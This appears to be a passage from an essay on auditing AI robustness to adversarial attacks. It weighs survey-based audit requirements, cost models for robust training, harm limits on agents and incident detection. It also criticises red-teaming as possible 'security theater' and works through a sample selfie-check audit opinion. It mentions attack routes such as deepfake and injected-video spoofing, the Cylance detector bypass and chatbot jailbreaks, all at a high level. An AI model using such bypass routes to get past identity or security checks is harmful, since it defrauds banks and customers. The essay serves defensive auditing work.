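| Threats and scope | Define the claim, the system's boundary and the disturbances covered, and justify what it leaves out | 81.25% |
| Attack tests | Probe the model with the chosen disturbances, using several methods if one is not enough | 81.25% |
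| Access | Specify what the auditor may inspect and how any restriction limits the conclusion | 79.69% |
| Limitations | Report the evidence, the limits of the findings and the remaining risks | 86.72% |
| Re-assessment | Repeat the assessment at intervals or after changes in data, users, attacks, the model or its deployment | 83.59% |
| Outside components | Identify them, assess what their failure would do, and explain how limited access to them restricts the conclusion | Not rated |

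The list is a reasonable starting point, but the survey is weak evidence that it works. About 40% of the respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, another 41% had one to three years, and 57% were aged 18 to 24. Only 42 of the 128 said they had taken part in robustness audits or assessments. At least 71.88% of respondents agreed with each requirement, but that level of agreement is easy to reach when people rate each item separately and don't have to choose between them on a fixed budget. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real robustness audits.

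Practitioners made finer distinctions in their comments than in their ratings. They pointed out that having a safeguard does not establish robustness, and one warned against "a conflation of auditing with engineering". They also wanted the amount of work to depend on the risk, and one cautioned against repeating an assessment after every minor change. That advice is hard to follow when assessing robustness to attacks, because a small update can have a large effect.

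A sound process can produce a weak system. By 2020, nearly all developers of new classifier defences tested them with adaptive attacks, as good practice required, yet Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they chose. An auditor's opinion on process can establish that a developer was careful and reported its results honestly. That helps a regulator decide whether the developer met its legal duties, but a buyer also needs to know how often the attacks succeeded, so the opinion should include the test results.

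### Limits on the harm

An auditor can sometimes assume that attackers will fool the model and ask what they would gain. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies have no immediate need for robust models, because attacks are unlikely or other measures handle them better.

Part of their case is a calculation. Let A be an ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model, that attacks fool the robust one no more often than ordinary inputs do, and that all errors cost the same. The robust model is then worth having only if

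z < p × A

If a standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model may lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, which means it must score at least 94.05%. This calculation favors the robust model through its assumptions about attacks and because it leaves out the extra cost of training. Even so, the average loss of 7.59 points that Bunzel found for CIFAR-10 models would be justified only if about 8% of inputs were attacks.

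The answer changes if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary mistake. If it costs c times as much, the same reasoning gives

z < (p × c × A) ÷ (1 − p + p × c)

With c at 100 and the other figures unchanged, the limit rises from 0.95 points to about 48. Raff and colleagues recognise this problem, noting that a borrower approved by mistake may repay the loan, while a fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that will not help recover it. The case against robust models therefore depends on how accurate the estimates of p and c are, and an auditor should ask the developer to justify both.

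Raff and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the risk without changing the model:

- Require a credit card or another form of registration before anyone can use the system.
- Add rules written by people that an attacker cannot easily satisfy.
- Retrain the model regularly, so that attacks prepared against the old version may stop working.
- Check a random sample of decisions by hand, which puts a limit on how common successful attacks can be.

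Raff and colleagues applied this thinking to eight published cases. In one, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese tax office and obtained $77 million with false invoices. The researchers would have preferred in-person registration and a cryptographic key to a more robust face-recognition model. In another, anyone could buy the antivirus program Cylance, take it apart and find text that made its detector treat malware as harmless. The researchers considered robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies in this case, because the attacker already had the product.

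They make exceptions for governments and their suppliers, for banks and other targets that offer a large reward, and for companies whose models go into other companies' products. Robustness also matters more once someone has stolen a model or its training data. For everyone else, they still recommend robustness as a long-term goal, since attackers will turn to the model when better security blocks easier attacks.

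Their table of which attacks are realistic rests partly on their judgement, and some attacks may be undocumented only because victims did not notice them or did not publish them. The many attempts to deceive the identity service ID.me suggest that attacks on identity checks, at least, are common. Berghoff and colleagues likewise want auditors to multiply the harm from a failure by its probability, including failures that attackers cause, and accept that this may lead to a decision not to use AI for the task.

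Limits on harm are easiest to defend when ordinary software enforces them. If a payment system prevents an AI agent from spending more than €200 a day from each customer's account, an auditor can check that limit without knowing anything about the model's robustness. But an attack that works on one copy of the agent may work on all of them, so with 10,000 customers the possible loss is €2 million a day. No such limit exists for a chatbot that reveals how to make a weapon, because the harm begins with the answer. This is the strongest objection to relying on limited harm, and it applies to the uses that worry regulators most.

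### Detection, repair and re-testing

An operator that notices an attack quickly can stop it from spreading. To attest that an operator can do this, an auditor has to test the response as well as read the incident plan. The auditor can run attacks from ordinary accounts without warning the staff who watch for them, and record how many attacks the staff detect and how long they take to block each one. After the repair, the auditor retries the original attack and variations on it. Owotogbe and colleagues similarly want operators to keep each problem on record until someone has re-tested it or formally accepted the risk, and to keep protected logs that let an investigator reconstruct what happened.

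If the operator detects all of 30 independent test attacks, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the operator misses fewer than 9.5% of similar attacks. The damage then depends on how quickly the operator makes repairs. A fraudster who can open 20 false accounts an hour would open 60 if the repair took three hours, but about 10,000 if it took three weeks.

This evidence is limited mainly because an operator can respond only to attacks it detects. A month without alerts may mean that nobody attacked or that the detector failed, and attacks designed to look like normal use are the hardest to include in a test. Repair also comes too late for harm that cannot be undone, and developers cannot repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

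### Whether such audits reassure falsely

All four findings are narrower than "this system is secure", but readers may not notice. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed AI red-teaming exercises and research and found little agreement on what the term means. Exercises differed in their purpose, what the testers attacked, the people and resources involved, and what anyone did with the results. A company can therefore say it has red-teamed its model whether two employees spent an afternoon on it or 20 specialists spent a month. Feffer and colleagues accept that red teaming can be valuable and that companies may do it well in private, but they argue that presenting it as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater".

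In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed grading audits on four AI Assurance Levels, which run from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the developer. The levels would let readers tell a brief inspection from a deep one and give developers a reason to allow more access.

Grading audits answers the complaint that nobody knows how thorough they were, but if a developer advertised only the level, buyers might well take it for a safety rating. The level describes how much confidence an auditor's conclusions deserve, not how well the model resists attack. An auditor could establish with the highest assurance that a model is easy to jailbreak. Feffer and colleagues' own remedy, a list of questions for planning and reporting an exercise, addresses this problem better because it covers what the testers attacked and what they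 found. The two proposals work best together, so that an audit report gives both the depth of the audit and a specific finding about the system.

### Two opinions on one selfie check

Suppose a laboratory has tested a service that compares a customer's selfie with the photograph in a passport. The figures are invented, but the test follows the FIDO Alliance's requirements for Level 2. A misleading opinion might read:

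> Version 3.1 passed independent testing to international standards. It blocked 98% of spoofing attempts, and the chance that it accepts an impostor is below 1 in 3,000. The service is secure against photographs, masks and deepfakes.

The same results support this opinion:

> In September 2026 the laboratory tested version 3.1 on four phone models, using the matching threshold that customers use and passport photographs read from the chip. Testers held 14 types of artefact up to the camera, including printed photographs, paper masks and deepfake videos on a screen. They spent at most seven days preparing each type and had no access to the software's code or weights. The service accepted the impostor in 42 of 2,100 attempts (2%), and the most successful type of artefact worked in 9 of 150 (6%). Both rates were within the limits set before the test, which were 4% overall and 7% for any one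 type. An attacker who used the most successful type for all five permitted tries would have about a 27% chance of success, if the tries are independent. In a separate test, 100 people presented their own faces without trying to deceive the service, and the upper end of the 80% confidence interval for false matches was below 1 in 3,000. The laboratory read the developer's account of how it blocks images fed directly into the software, but did not attack that protection. It also did not test silicone masks, forged passports, or whether an attacker can get more tries by opening a new account. This opinion covers version 3.1 with these settings until September 2027. It lapses earlier if the developer changes the model, the threshold or the supported phones, or if a new type of artefact defeats the service within the same limits on time and access.

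The first sentence of the misleading opinion gives no pass mark. ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not set one, so "passed" has no clear meaning until the laboratory states the limits it applied and confirms that it chose them before testing.

The 98% is an average over artefacts that the testers selected. Adding more crude printed photographs would raise it without making the service safer. A real attacker would choose the artefact that works best and use every try, which would raise the chance of success from the 2% average to 27%.

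The 1 in 3,000 figure applies to strangers who show their own faces. The FIDO Alliance warns that this rate provides no information about a dedicated attack, so calling these people "impostors" is the most serious error in the opinion. The report should also state the 80% confidence level, since many readers would assume 95%.

The claim "secure against deepfakes" is much broader than what was tested. The testers played deepfakes on a screen in front of the camera, but an attacker can also bypass the camera and feed a video straight into the software. The FIDO Alliance currently requires only that the developer document its protection against this second attack and that the laboratory check the document. Its programme for selfie checks also leaves the authenticity of the passport to a separate certification, so the face check alone can't stop a fraudster who has put his own photograph in a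 forged passport.

The misleading opinion also omits the threshold, the phones and the expiry date. A developer that received too many complaints from genuine customers could loosen the threshold the following week and keep quoting the result.

A published report that named the most effective artefact would help attackers. ISO/IEC 30107-3, as it appears on the Czech standards portal Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh, allows reports for general circulation to leave out or generalise sensitive information, such as how testers made an artefact. The defensible opinion gives the best artefact's success rate without identifying the artefact. From that opinion, a bank can see that it needs a passport check, a test of injected video and probably a second proof of identity before it opens an account.
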